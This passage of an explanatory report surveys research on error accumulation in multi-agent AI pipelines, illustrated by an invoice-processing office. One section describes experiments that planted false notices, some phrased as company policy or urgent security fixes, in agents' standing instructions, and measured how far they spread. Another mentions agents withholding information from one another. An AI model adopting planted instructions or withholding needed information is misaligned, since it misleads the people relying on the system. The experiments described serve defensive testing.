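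The attempted fixes were less encouraging than the reasoning result. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Taking a majority vote among several answers each turn helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but this task requires remembering only the latest total.

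*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests a different remedy on another long counting task. When the count in the model's own history was wrong, the wrong value persisted. When the correct count was stated before every message, the model made no counting errors, even under a disruption that otherwise caused them. Adding text of the same length without the count worked less well, and the benefit of stating the count just once did not reliably last. However, the correct count came from outside the system, and a working system would need a source for it.

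The office does have such a source for some facts. Its harness can insert the supplier and order numbers from the database into each request, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its own earlier messages. The harness can also start a new session for each invoice, because if one session handles 200 invoices, a mistake on the twelfth stays in the history for the remaining 188.

### Half-lives and task length

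Real tasks rarely come with a step count, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and reported the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that the results fit pⁿ fairly well, with minutes of human work in place of steps. On this reading, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute (a constant hazard), METR's 50% figure is the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

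The half-life model predicts that an agent can succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, so the shorter length was about a quarter of the longer. For 99% success, the predicted length is about a seventieth, or under a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are sequences of steps in which failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success fell off more slowly than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the model would predict 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%.

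In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdraws the assumption of a constant hazard and accepts a newer analysis that used a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

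That also lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks. For an agent with a 50% length of one hour, the half-life model puts the 99% length at 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 puts it at about three seconds. METR's own curve, which has a different shape and fits slightly better, gives a 99% length about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that these 99% lengths are very uncertain, so an office that needs 99% reliability cannot get a usable figure from any of these curves.

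The overall hazard can fall even when the hazard within each task stays constant. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% error rate per step and half have a 10% rate, and neither rate changes. After ten steps, 63% of attempts are still error-free. If the overall rate were constant, 39% would be error-free after 20 steps, but the actual figure is 47%. It is higher because most attempts at the hard tasks fail within the first ten steps, leaving mainly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

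Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the stronger claim that no curve of either shape, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If an agent that solves a task once nearly always solves it again, the tasks differ a great deal in difficulty, and more of the apparent decline comes from the mix of tasks. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the results counted against a constant or falling hazard. In the later release, the results depended on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

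These results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like an extended short one. If it doesn't, the same numbers could mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. The paper is also a preprint by a single author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so its positive finding deserves more caution than its warning about the curves.

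It isn't clear that long tasks fail because they are chains of steps, each of which can go wrong. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's length as something like a chess rating. The agent's chance of success depends on the gap between its own rating and the task's, and this model fits the data about as well as the chain model. On this view, a four-hour task is a single harder task rather than four one-hour tasks in a row. The difference matters to designers because extra checks along the way help with a chain of small slips but may do nothing for a task that is too hard for the agent.

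### What happens to a document after many edits

It is easier to see errors build up over a chain of steps when a model edits the same document repeatedly, as agents might edit a supplier file over several months. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives this editing. It contains 310 work environments built around real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

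Writing the correct result of every edit would have been expensive, so the researchers used round trips. A model makes an edit and is then told to reverse it, in a new session with no memory of the first. A perfect model would return the original document. In one accounting task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. A program written for each field then compares the result with the original and scores their similarity, shown here out of 100. In the recipe program, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

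Nineteen models each made ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, with some irrelevant files alongside the document. The table's last column shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Constant-rate prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
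| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but differed by nearly 16 points after ten, so a short test would have been a poor guide to choosing between them. Losses also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score at 98 or above in only 11 of the 52 fields.

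Every model in the table did better than the constant-rate prediction. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ended at 73.1 rather than the predicted 55. This could happen even if the models repaired none of their errors, because a similarity score gives partial credit, while pⁿ is the chance that a task contains no errors at all. A long ledger with one wrong amount might score 99, and a second mistake in that same amount may not lower the score further. Most of the environments also had fewer than ten edits to choose from, so later rounds repeated earlier edits, which may already have done whatever damage they tend to do. The average also mixes fields where almost nothing goes wrong with fields where most of the damage comes early, which slows the decline just as a mix of easy and hard tasks does.

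Laban and colleagues also report a measure closer to survival, the share of runs with at least one critical failure (a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip). For Claude Opus 4.6, 86% of runs got through the first round trip without one. At a constant failure rate, 23% would have got through all ten, but about 50% did. The decline slows on this measure too, so partial credit cannot fully explain the slowdown, though the mix of fields still could. Repair is an unlikely explanation because each session had access only to the current version of the document. A model might detect that a total no longer added up, but it could not look up the original value of an amount that an earlier session had changed.

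In the same analysis, critical failures, rather than an accumulation of small errors, accounted for at least 80% of the total loss, and many round trips were nearly perfect. An office that checks a few edits and finds no errors therefore learns little about the rare edit that ruins a file. Counting rows might catch the damage from weaker models, which mostly deleted content, but not the damage from the strongest models, which mostly corrupted content without removing it.

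Scores fell further on longer documents and over longer runs. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and at 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Over 100 interactions on the standard documents, its score fell below 60, and the decline slowed but did not level off.

The researchers also tested four GPT models in a basic harness with tools to read files, write files and run code. The models scored 6 points lower on average with the harness than without it, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. This suggests that tools alone don't prevent corruption. But the researchers say they had not optimised the harness, and the benchmark leaves out jobs that a short program could do, which is where running code helps most. The result can't be assumed to hold for a harness that keeps the original, compares each new version with it and rejects changes that nobody asked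 for.

A round-trip test cannot show which of the two edits did the damage, and it covers only edits that a model can reverse. In about one step in six, the models carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the reversal easier and the scores a little too high. The scores will also go out of date quickly. The final score rose from 14.7 for the tested version of GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. Because the benchmark is public, an office can run it on the model it plans to use.

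### Measuring the office's own error rate

The 0.5% in the invoice example can't be taken from any of these studies, so the office has to measure it by comparing a random sample of each step's results with the original documents. Even if a clerk checks 300 invoices and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which would mean ten bad invoices a day from that step alone. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the clerk would have to check about 3,000 invoices and find no errors.

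Testing the whole chain is also useful, because pⁿ is only a prediction. The office could run the same invoices through the first step, the first two, the first three and then all four, several times each, and count the faulty ones at every length. If each step looks 99.5% accurate on its own but the full chain produces 35 faulty invoices a day instead of the predicted 20, the extra faults have a cause that the separate tests didn't cover. The read step might write dates in a format that the match step misreads, or mistakes might carry over from one invoice to the next within a long session.

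## Tracing how one error spreads between AI agents

The pⁿ model accounts for how many errors occur but not how far each one spreads. In a group of agents, the spread depends largely on which agents receive which outputs and whether any of them can check a wrong statement against other information.

### Routes from one agent to another

Suppose the read agent wrongly concludes that Harlow Print has changed its name to Harlow Paint. The error spreads most directly through a message, such as when the read agent passes the invoice to the match agent under the wrong name. The read agent might also save the name change in notes that all the agents share. A search tool might later retrieve the mismatched invoice as a precedent for a new one. If an agent updates the supplier file, the error also reaches staff and any other software that uses the file.

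A message usually matters only for the current job, but a note or record lasts until somebody removes it. The position paper *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored error can later look like supporting evidence. When the next Harlow Print invoice arrives, the read agent finds the name change in the notes and treats its own earlier mistake as evidence. A summary can make this worse by keeping the conclusion but leaving out the smudged letterhead it was based on.

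### Why repetition looks like confirmation

Suppose a name change is as likely as not, and each agent is right 90% of the time. If one agent reports a change, the odds are 9 to 1 that it happened. Three independent reports make them 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if the match and approve agents merely repeated what the read agent wrote, the odds are still 9 to 1, so there is a one in ten chance that all three are wrong. In both cases, the log records three agents in agreement. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate sources, and even models that never communicate can make the same error.

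Discussion between agents can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism among agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often either failure happens.

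### A model of the spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of epidemics to follow one false statement through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the statement drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. Each agent whose output it receives has a separate chance β of passing the statement on, provided that the sender has adopted it. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the statement, then in the next round

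new sᵢ = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × fᵢ

where fᵢ is the chance that at least one sender passes the statement on. To get fᵢ, multiply together (1 − β × sⱼ) for every sender j, which gives the chance that none of them does, and subtract the result from 1.

While the statement is still rare, fᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the senders' probabilities. The whole network then follows a simple rule: each round multiplies the list of probabilities by (1 − δ)I + βA. Here A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent's output enters another's context and a 0 everywhere else, and I leaves the list unchanged. The long-run growth factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues). It measures how strongly the network multiplies something that keeps circulating in it. A small error grows if the factor is above 1, which means

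β × ρ(A) > δ

In a group of five fully connected agents, each receives the output of the other four, so the spectral radius is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to such a group. Multiplying β by the radius gives 1.48, about 60 times δ. An error multiplies by about 2.5 in each round while it is rare, which isn't long in a group of five. If one agent starts with the error, the full formula gives average adoption of 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three.

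Better self-correction alone could not prevent this growth, because δ would have to reach 1.48 and a probability can't exceed 1. With δ at 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.00625. Removing links would prevent it only if every loop were removed, since any network with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1.

### Where the condition fails

Removing every loop doesn't make a network safe, though. The table shows the condition applied to three of the networks Xie and colleagues tested, each with five agents.

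| Network | β | δ | Spectral radius | β × radius | Measured adoption after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The chain has a radius of zero because the error only moves down it and never returns to an earlier agent. The condition therefore predicts no growth, however large β is. Yet the error has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of getting through all four links at the first attempt, and later rounds provide further attempts.

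The condition describes the long run. Nothing in a chain passes the error back to the first agent, so in the model the error eventually dies out as agents correct themselves. But at a correction rate of 0.005, the first agent keeps the error for an average of 200 rounds, while the job lasts only five.

Xie and colleagues call the chain a "layered" network and fit the same equations to it, but they don't discuss its zero radius. Their fit also starts all five agents at the same partial level of adoption, so it doesn't test whether the model can track an error from the first agent to the last. In a variant of the chain, each link has a 30% chance of also running backwards. A single backward link creates a loop and raises the radius to at least 1, which under the condition would normally make this network more dangerous than the plain chain, but measured adoption was lower, at 82%.

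The condition is still useful for finding loops in which an error can reinforce itself. For a chain, counting the agents downstream of each step makes more sense. The accounts office's four steps form a chain with a radius of 0. If all four agents read and write the same notes file, however, each agent's output can reach the other three, and the radius becomes 3.

There is also reason for caution about the fitted numbers, because the false statement in these tests was a meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if the codeword appeared in its output. Copying a codeword is much easier than relying on a false claim. When the researchers fitted the model to records of attacks with real content, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 in the codeword tests. They describe the condition as a heuristic rather than a calibrated prediction.

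### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested six popular frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents adopted it. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

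In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks built around a hub, an error that began at the hub reached every agent. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI, because it had to get past the hub first.

These figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because models learn to treat standing instructions as authoritative. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result, although it did so in 47% of runs when MetaGPT worked on maths problems. Claims that an attacker presented as company policy or an urgent security fix affected the result far more often.

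### Tracing each statement to its origin

To stop the spread, Xie and colleagues built a software layer that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. The layer passes claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the layer either forwards it with a warning or checks it against outside evidence, depending on the operating mode.

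The paper's summary reports success in "at least 89% of runs", where success means that the planted claim did not end up in the final result. The 89% is the average for the least thorough mode across three frameworks and three styles of planted claim. The most thorough mode averaged 94%. The lowest success rate was 58%, for LangGraph in the least thorough mode with a claim phrased as policy.

Tracing alone had almost no effect. When the researchers kept the screening but removed the ability to block a message or send it back, the success rate fell to 3%, against 2% with no defence. An office that records the origin of every statement but lets the pay step continue regardless should expect a similar result.

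In the model, the defence works mainly by lowering β. In a fully connected group built with AutoGen, it cut β from 0.26 to 0.05 and final adoption from 76% to 17%, or to 8% in the most thorough mode. The spectral radius ρ(A) was 3, so β × ρ(A) was still 0.15, above the fitted δ of zero. The condition therefore still predicts growth, but slow enough that the work finished before the error had spread widely. The error might spread further in a longer job.

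The most thorough mode used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the least thorough. The layer also needs an accurate record to compare claims with. In a separate test, the small model that does the first comparison was right about only 80% of the claims it passed as following from the evidence. If "Harlow Print is now Harlow Paint" enters the record as confirmed, the layer will approve every later repetition of it.

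### Do more agents dampen errors or amplify them?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about chains. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each model wrote a new answer after receiving the question and all the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also followed individual claims from one model to the next. They classed 35% as corrected and 19% as weakened, while the error persisted in 21% and got worse in 7%.

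Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. The reported averages show that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main experiment, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then LLaMA-3-70B, so a fall along the chain could mean only that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. In a further test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it answered last and 0.42 when it answered first, so seeing earlier answers does seem to help, though by less than the headline figure.

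The chains also lost some correct material. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and the chains deleted or overcorrected about 15% of the tracked claims. A single model with access to retrieved documents made more unsupported claims than the three-model chain but had higher accuracy, at 0.815. For an accounts office, a missing order number is better than a wrong one, but it still leaves the match step without a number to use.

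Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by Google and MIT researchers, compared single agents with four ways of organising a group, using similar computing budgets. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work separately, 7.8 for agents that all talk to each other, 5.1 for a mixture of hub and direct links, and 4.4 for a central coordinator. It's easy to read 17.2 as 17 times as many errors. The figure is actually an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The ratio of failed tasks between groups and single agents was only about 1.1 to 1.3. (A 17-fold increase would be impossible for any agent that already fails more than 6% of the time.)

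Results also varied greatly by task. With a central coordinator, success on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%, because agents could research different parts of a question at once. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 57% to 28%. Agents working separately did worse still, at 17%. Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that adding agents to invoice processing that already works 98% of the time could make it worse. The models tested date from 2025, so the 45% threshold may be different for newer ones.

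The amplification figure is highest for agents that never exchange messages. The system joins these agents' outputs together, so their errors go straight into the final answer without spreading from one agent to another. A coordinator, or hub, can catch those errors, which makes it a good place for a check. This fits the finding of Xie and colleagues that few errors get from a worker past the hub. But the coordinator's own errors are dangerous because it sends them to every agent.

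Xie's and Jamshidi's results probably conflict because the later agents differed in what they could check. A model can correct a false claim about photosynthesis because it learned about the subject in training, but it may have nothing to compare with a notice about a change of data source. The office is much closer to the second situation, because no model learns Harlow Print's current bank account in training. Adding agents is likely to reduce the office's errors only if some of them go back to the original document or the supplier file. Jamshidi and colleagues list chains with planted errors among their tests, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but they report no separate results for them.

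Many failures in groups of agents don't involve a false statement. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. They attribute 44% of the failures to system design, 32% to misalignment between agents and 24% to poor checking of the work. In one type of misalignment, an agent withholds information another agent needs. This omission leaves no claim to trace, so a model of how false claims spread would miss it.

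*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. If the office's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, each side keeps its records private, so the office can trace an error only as far as the message it arrived in.

### Testing the office's own network

The office can measure how errors spread between its own agents instead of using the β from a codeword experiment. It first draws a box for each agent and each shared store, including the notes, the supplier file and the search index. It then draws an arrow from each agent to every agent or store that receives its output, and from each store to every agent that reads it. The list of delegated decisions already shows most of these connections.

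The next step is to mark the hubs, which are boxes with many outgoing arrows, and the loops, which are paths that return to their starting box. In the office, the shared notes will probably be a hub and part of a loop. A loop that passes through a file is easy to miss because one pass around it may take a week.

The office then plants one harmless false statement in a test copy of the system that can't send money. One suitable statement is "Harlow Print's order numbers now begin with HP7", which is specific enough to recognise and could change how the match step works. The statement should go into an ordinary output, such as the read agent's record, because putting it in standing instructions would exaggerate the spread. At each step, a tester counts the agents that rely on the statement, leaving out any that mention it only to reject it. Running the same invoices several times with and without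 the statement helps show which agents rely on it and which only repeat it.

The share of exposed agents that adopt the statement at the next step gives a rough estimate of β, and the share that later drop it gives one for δ. The tester should run the exercise at least 20 times each from a hub, an ordinary worker and the notes file. Even if nothing spreads in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Afterwards, the tester deletes the statement from every store on the diagram and processes another batch of invoices in new sessions to check whether the statement comes back, which would mean the diagram is missing an arrow.

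## Planting faults to measure detection

The false notice about Harlow Print's order numbers was a small example of fault injection, planting faults to see whether a system notices and recovers. Because the tester knows what is wrong and where, they can count the errors the system missed, which is hard to do with real invoices. Testers can therefore use fault injection to measure the detection rate and false alarm rate, which were assumed in the earlier formulas.

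Engineers planted faults in systems long before AI agents existed. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, credits Arlat and colleagues' 1990 work with the basic procedure for injecting hardware and software faults. Netflix later used a set of programs called the Simian Army to cause failures in its live service and check that the service could withstand them, a practice that became known as chaos engineering. The accounts office's planted faults belong in the test copy because a payment is hard to get back, whereas a video service can lose a server for a few minutes without much harm.

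Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that this tradition measured recovery rather than awareness, because ordinary software has no awareness to measure. Engineers can, however, measure the diagnostic coverage of its error checks. An agent writes about what it is doing, so a tester can find out whether it noticed a problem as well as whether it solved it.

### How to run a test

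The tester starts by choosing fault types, and real failures are the best source. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned at least one normal-looking wrong answer. Ten ignored a filter whose name was slightly wrong and counted every record instead of the matching ones, which in one case made the count 691 times too large. Three ignored a filter value that contained a typo. The office's equivalent would be an order lookup that ignores the supplier's name and returns open orders from every supplier.

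The mix of fault types can affect the result more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues planted six types of error in *RITE*. The models completed 51% of tasks when the error replaced one entity with a similar one, as with Harlow Print and Harlow Paint, but only 14% when it made a category too broad or too narrow. They noticed wrong numbers most often (34%), yet completed only 22% of those tasks. An overall average depends on how many faults of each type the tester planted, so the office should report results for each type separately.

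The tester then plants one fault at a time, at a known step, and confirms that it took effect. Two of Kraishan's fault types could occur only if the agent called a particular tool, and they occurred in 71% and 74% of the trials meant to contain them. Counting the other trials as successes would have made the agents look better than they were, so Kraishan excluded those trials.

Every faulty case also needs a matched clean case, with the same invoice, instructions and model but no fault. It's best to mix the two kinds of run in random order, so that if the vendor changes the model halfway through, the change affects both. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) took the same precaution when comparing agents with and without one remedy.

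Finally, the tester scores four things separately. Suppose the fault makes the order lookup return £1,300 for Harlow Print's £1,900 order.

| Score | Question for the tester |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Did the agent treat the £1,300 as a problem? |
| Change of plan | Did its next action differ from the lookup that went wrong? |
| Recovery | Did the invoice end up where it does in a clean run? |
| Repetition | Did the agent call the same tool three or more times in a row? |

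A single pass mark wouldn't show which fix an agent needs. If the agent never notices the £1,300, it needs a check on the lookup. If it notices but keeps repeating the lookup, it needs a second source for the amount.

### 1,920 trials with loud and silent faults

Kraishan scored agents this way on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an established test of tool use. The tasks involve simulated services such as a file system, travel booking and share trading. Because these services run as ordinary programs, Kraishan could intercept each tool call and change what it returned.

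Three of the four faults were loud: the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed. In the fourth, silent fault, the call succeeded but the result contained a number that was off by 20% to 60%, a list with an item missing, or a field with the wrong content. Each fault occurred once, usually early in the task. Six models attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without one. Two of the models then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction to check each result, but this did not improve detection. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of the resulting 1,920 trials.

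Another language model scored whether the agent had noticed a fault. It was given the tool call, the tool's result and the agent's next message, but not whether the trial contained a fault.

| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a clean run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not scored | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
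| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value (silent) | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

The agents treated loud errors as problems in 91.3% of trials and silent errors in 58.8%. The three loud faults require different responses, but the agents flagged them at rates within half a percentage point of each other. This suggests the agents were mostly reacting to the error message. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as the size of the tank when a tool reports how much fuel is in it.

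### Why the clean runs change the reading

It would be easy to read 58.8% as the detection rate for silent errors. But the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials where the tool call had succeeded, so some of their remarks in the faulty trials probably had nothing to do with the planted error. If those remarks were just as common in the faulty trials, and d is the true detection rate, then

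58.8% = d + (1 − d) × 26.8%

which makes d about 44%. The same correction lowers the figure for loud errors only slightly, from 91% to 88%. It is a rough correction, because the clean trials were scored at their midpoint and the silent errors mostly came earlier. The scoring itself was imperfect too. The judge agreed with a human reader on 86% of the trials that both scored, and an agent that noticed an error but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

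Kraishan counted a trial as a recovery if the service's records ended up exactly as they did in a separate clean run by the same model. After a silent error, 60.4% of trials met that standard. Even without an error, two runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the error might account for a drop of about three points, which is well within the variation between runs. Of the faults tested, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The match rate between clean runs also varied widely by model, from 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 42% for three of the others.

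Silent errors can still do harm that the recovery score misses. The planted error changed only what the tool returned, and the score covers only the service's records. If an agent read the wrong balance and reported it to a manager, the records would stay correct and the trial would count as a recovery. The score also doesn't measure whether the clean run was right.

Agents that noticed a fault recovered no more often than those that didn't (55.6% against 55.7%), but this comparison pools faults that differ in how easy they are to notice and to recover from. Among trials with the same fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed it. Part of that difference came from some models noticing faults more often than others, and after Kraishan controlled for the model, the rest could have been due to chance.

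The repetition scores have no clean baseline, and some tasks may need three calls to one tool anyway. Agents repeated a call with the same arguments in under 2% of trials, so most of the repetition came from trying variations rather than getting stuck in a loop.

The six models formed three pairs, each with one model that reasons at length before answering and a related model that doesn't. The reasoning models noticed faults 9 points less often and changed their next action 10 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen3 pair. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule, but the results are reason enough for an office to test a reasoning model before assuming it is more careful.

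All six models were small or fairly old. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest line, and DeepSeek and Qwen have since released newer generations. Better models may well notice more errors, but the gap between obvious and silent errors also appears in stronger models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 identified and tried to address 58% of obvious failures but only 34% of silent errors, and no other model did better on the silent ones.

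### Where and when to plant the fault

An agent that chooses its own steps may never reach a planted fault, or may reach it with more information than another agent would have. Three benchmarks handle this in different ways. Gupta's ReliabilityBench makes tool calls fail at random. ToolMaze, from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), attaches each fault to a chosen tool. RITE puts the fault into a recorded history before the agent starts.

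| Benchmark | What it plants | When | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench (Gupta) | Timeouts, rate limits, and partial, outdated or reformatted data | At random, on about one call in six | Agents recovered from 73 of 99 error messages |
| ToolMaze (Zhu and colleagues) | Loud and silent faults, some of which clear on a retry | On the first use of a chosen tool or one of its substitutes | Recovery was 37 points lower after silent faults |
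| RITE (Zhang and colleagues) | A plausible wrong value, or an obvious failure in its place | In the history that the agent inherits | Silent errors roughly halved task success |

Random faults give a fair picture of average performance if real faults also occur at random. They are less useful for finding out how an agent handles a particular fault. Gupta's scheduling runs need about two calls each, so with faults on 17.5% of calls, about two-thirds of them would contain no fault. The travel runs need more than five calls each, so about a third would contain none. The agents would therefore look better at handling faults on the scheduling tasks even if they handled faults equally badly on both.

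Gupta also reports that rate limits, where a service refuses further requests for a while, did the most damage. Agents completed 93.75% of tasks with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts, but each fault had only 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. The recovery count in the table covers only explicit error messages, so it doesn't measure recovery from partial or outdated data. The two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old.

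When several tools can do the same job, ToolMaze plants the fault in whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. Every model receives the same faulty response. Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on 400 tasks, once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, the models recovered from 81% of loud faults and about 28% of silent ones if the fault cleared on a retry. If it lasted, they recovered from 38% of loud faults and about 18% of silent ones. When a lasting fault leaves no other way to do the task, ToolMaze counts stopping and saying so as a recovery. The office should score its own agents the same way, because an agent that pays an invoice without a matching order has done worse than one that stops.

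ToolMaze's silent faults include contradictory records, missing fields and physically impossible values. An attentive agent could catch many of these from the response alone, but it would need the original invoice to see that "Harlow Paint" is wrong. Agents might recover from errors like that even less often.

Zhang and colleagues start every agent from the same corrupted history, which controls for what happened before the fault. Suppose the office tests two match agents that choose their own steps. One looks up the supplier's address before the fault occurs, which gives it a fact that contradicts the wrong name. The other goes straight to the order book. If the first agent does better, the tester can't tell whether it is better at spotting errors or just had more evidence. With a shared history, both agents have read the same records and face the same wrong value at the same point.

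The drawback of a shared history is that the agent didn't create it, so the result leaves out both the address a careful agent would have looked up and the trouble a careless one would have caused earlier. A shared history is therefore better for comparing two models, and a free run is better for testing the office's whole system.

The tester also has to decide whether the fault should persist when the agent retries. RITE's faults disappear when the agent calls the tool again, but those in Dip and colleagues' benchmark repeat on every call. A tester who plants only faults that disappear may conclude that retrying is enough.

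### Measuring how much runs vary

Comparing results with clean runs requires knowing how much clean runs differ from one another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general research tasks and one for customer service (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the vendor allowed it, but runs still differed for reasons such as rounding and server load.

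Their main measure is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. Other measures compare which kinds of action the agent took, the order it took them in, and how much the cost and running time varied.

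Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. An office clerk who audits agents and has learned what a normal run looks like will therefore keep seeing runs that look unusual but are fine.

A high score doesn't mean that the agent is right, since an approve step that passes a 4% overcharge every month is perfectly consistent. The score is also slightly too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.2 rather than 0, so the office should compare agents only on equal numbers of runs.

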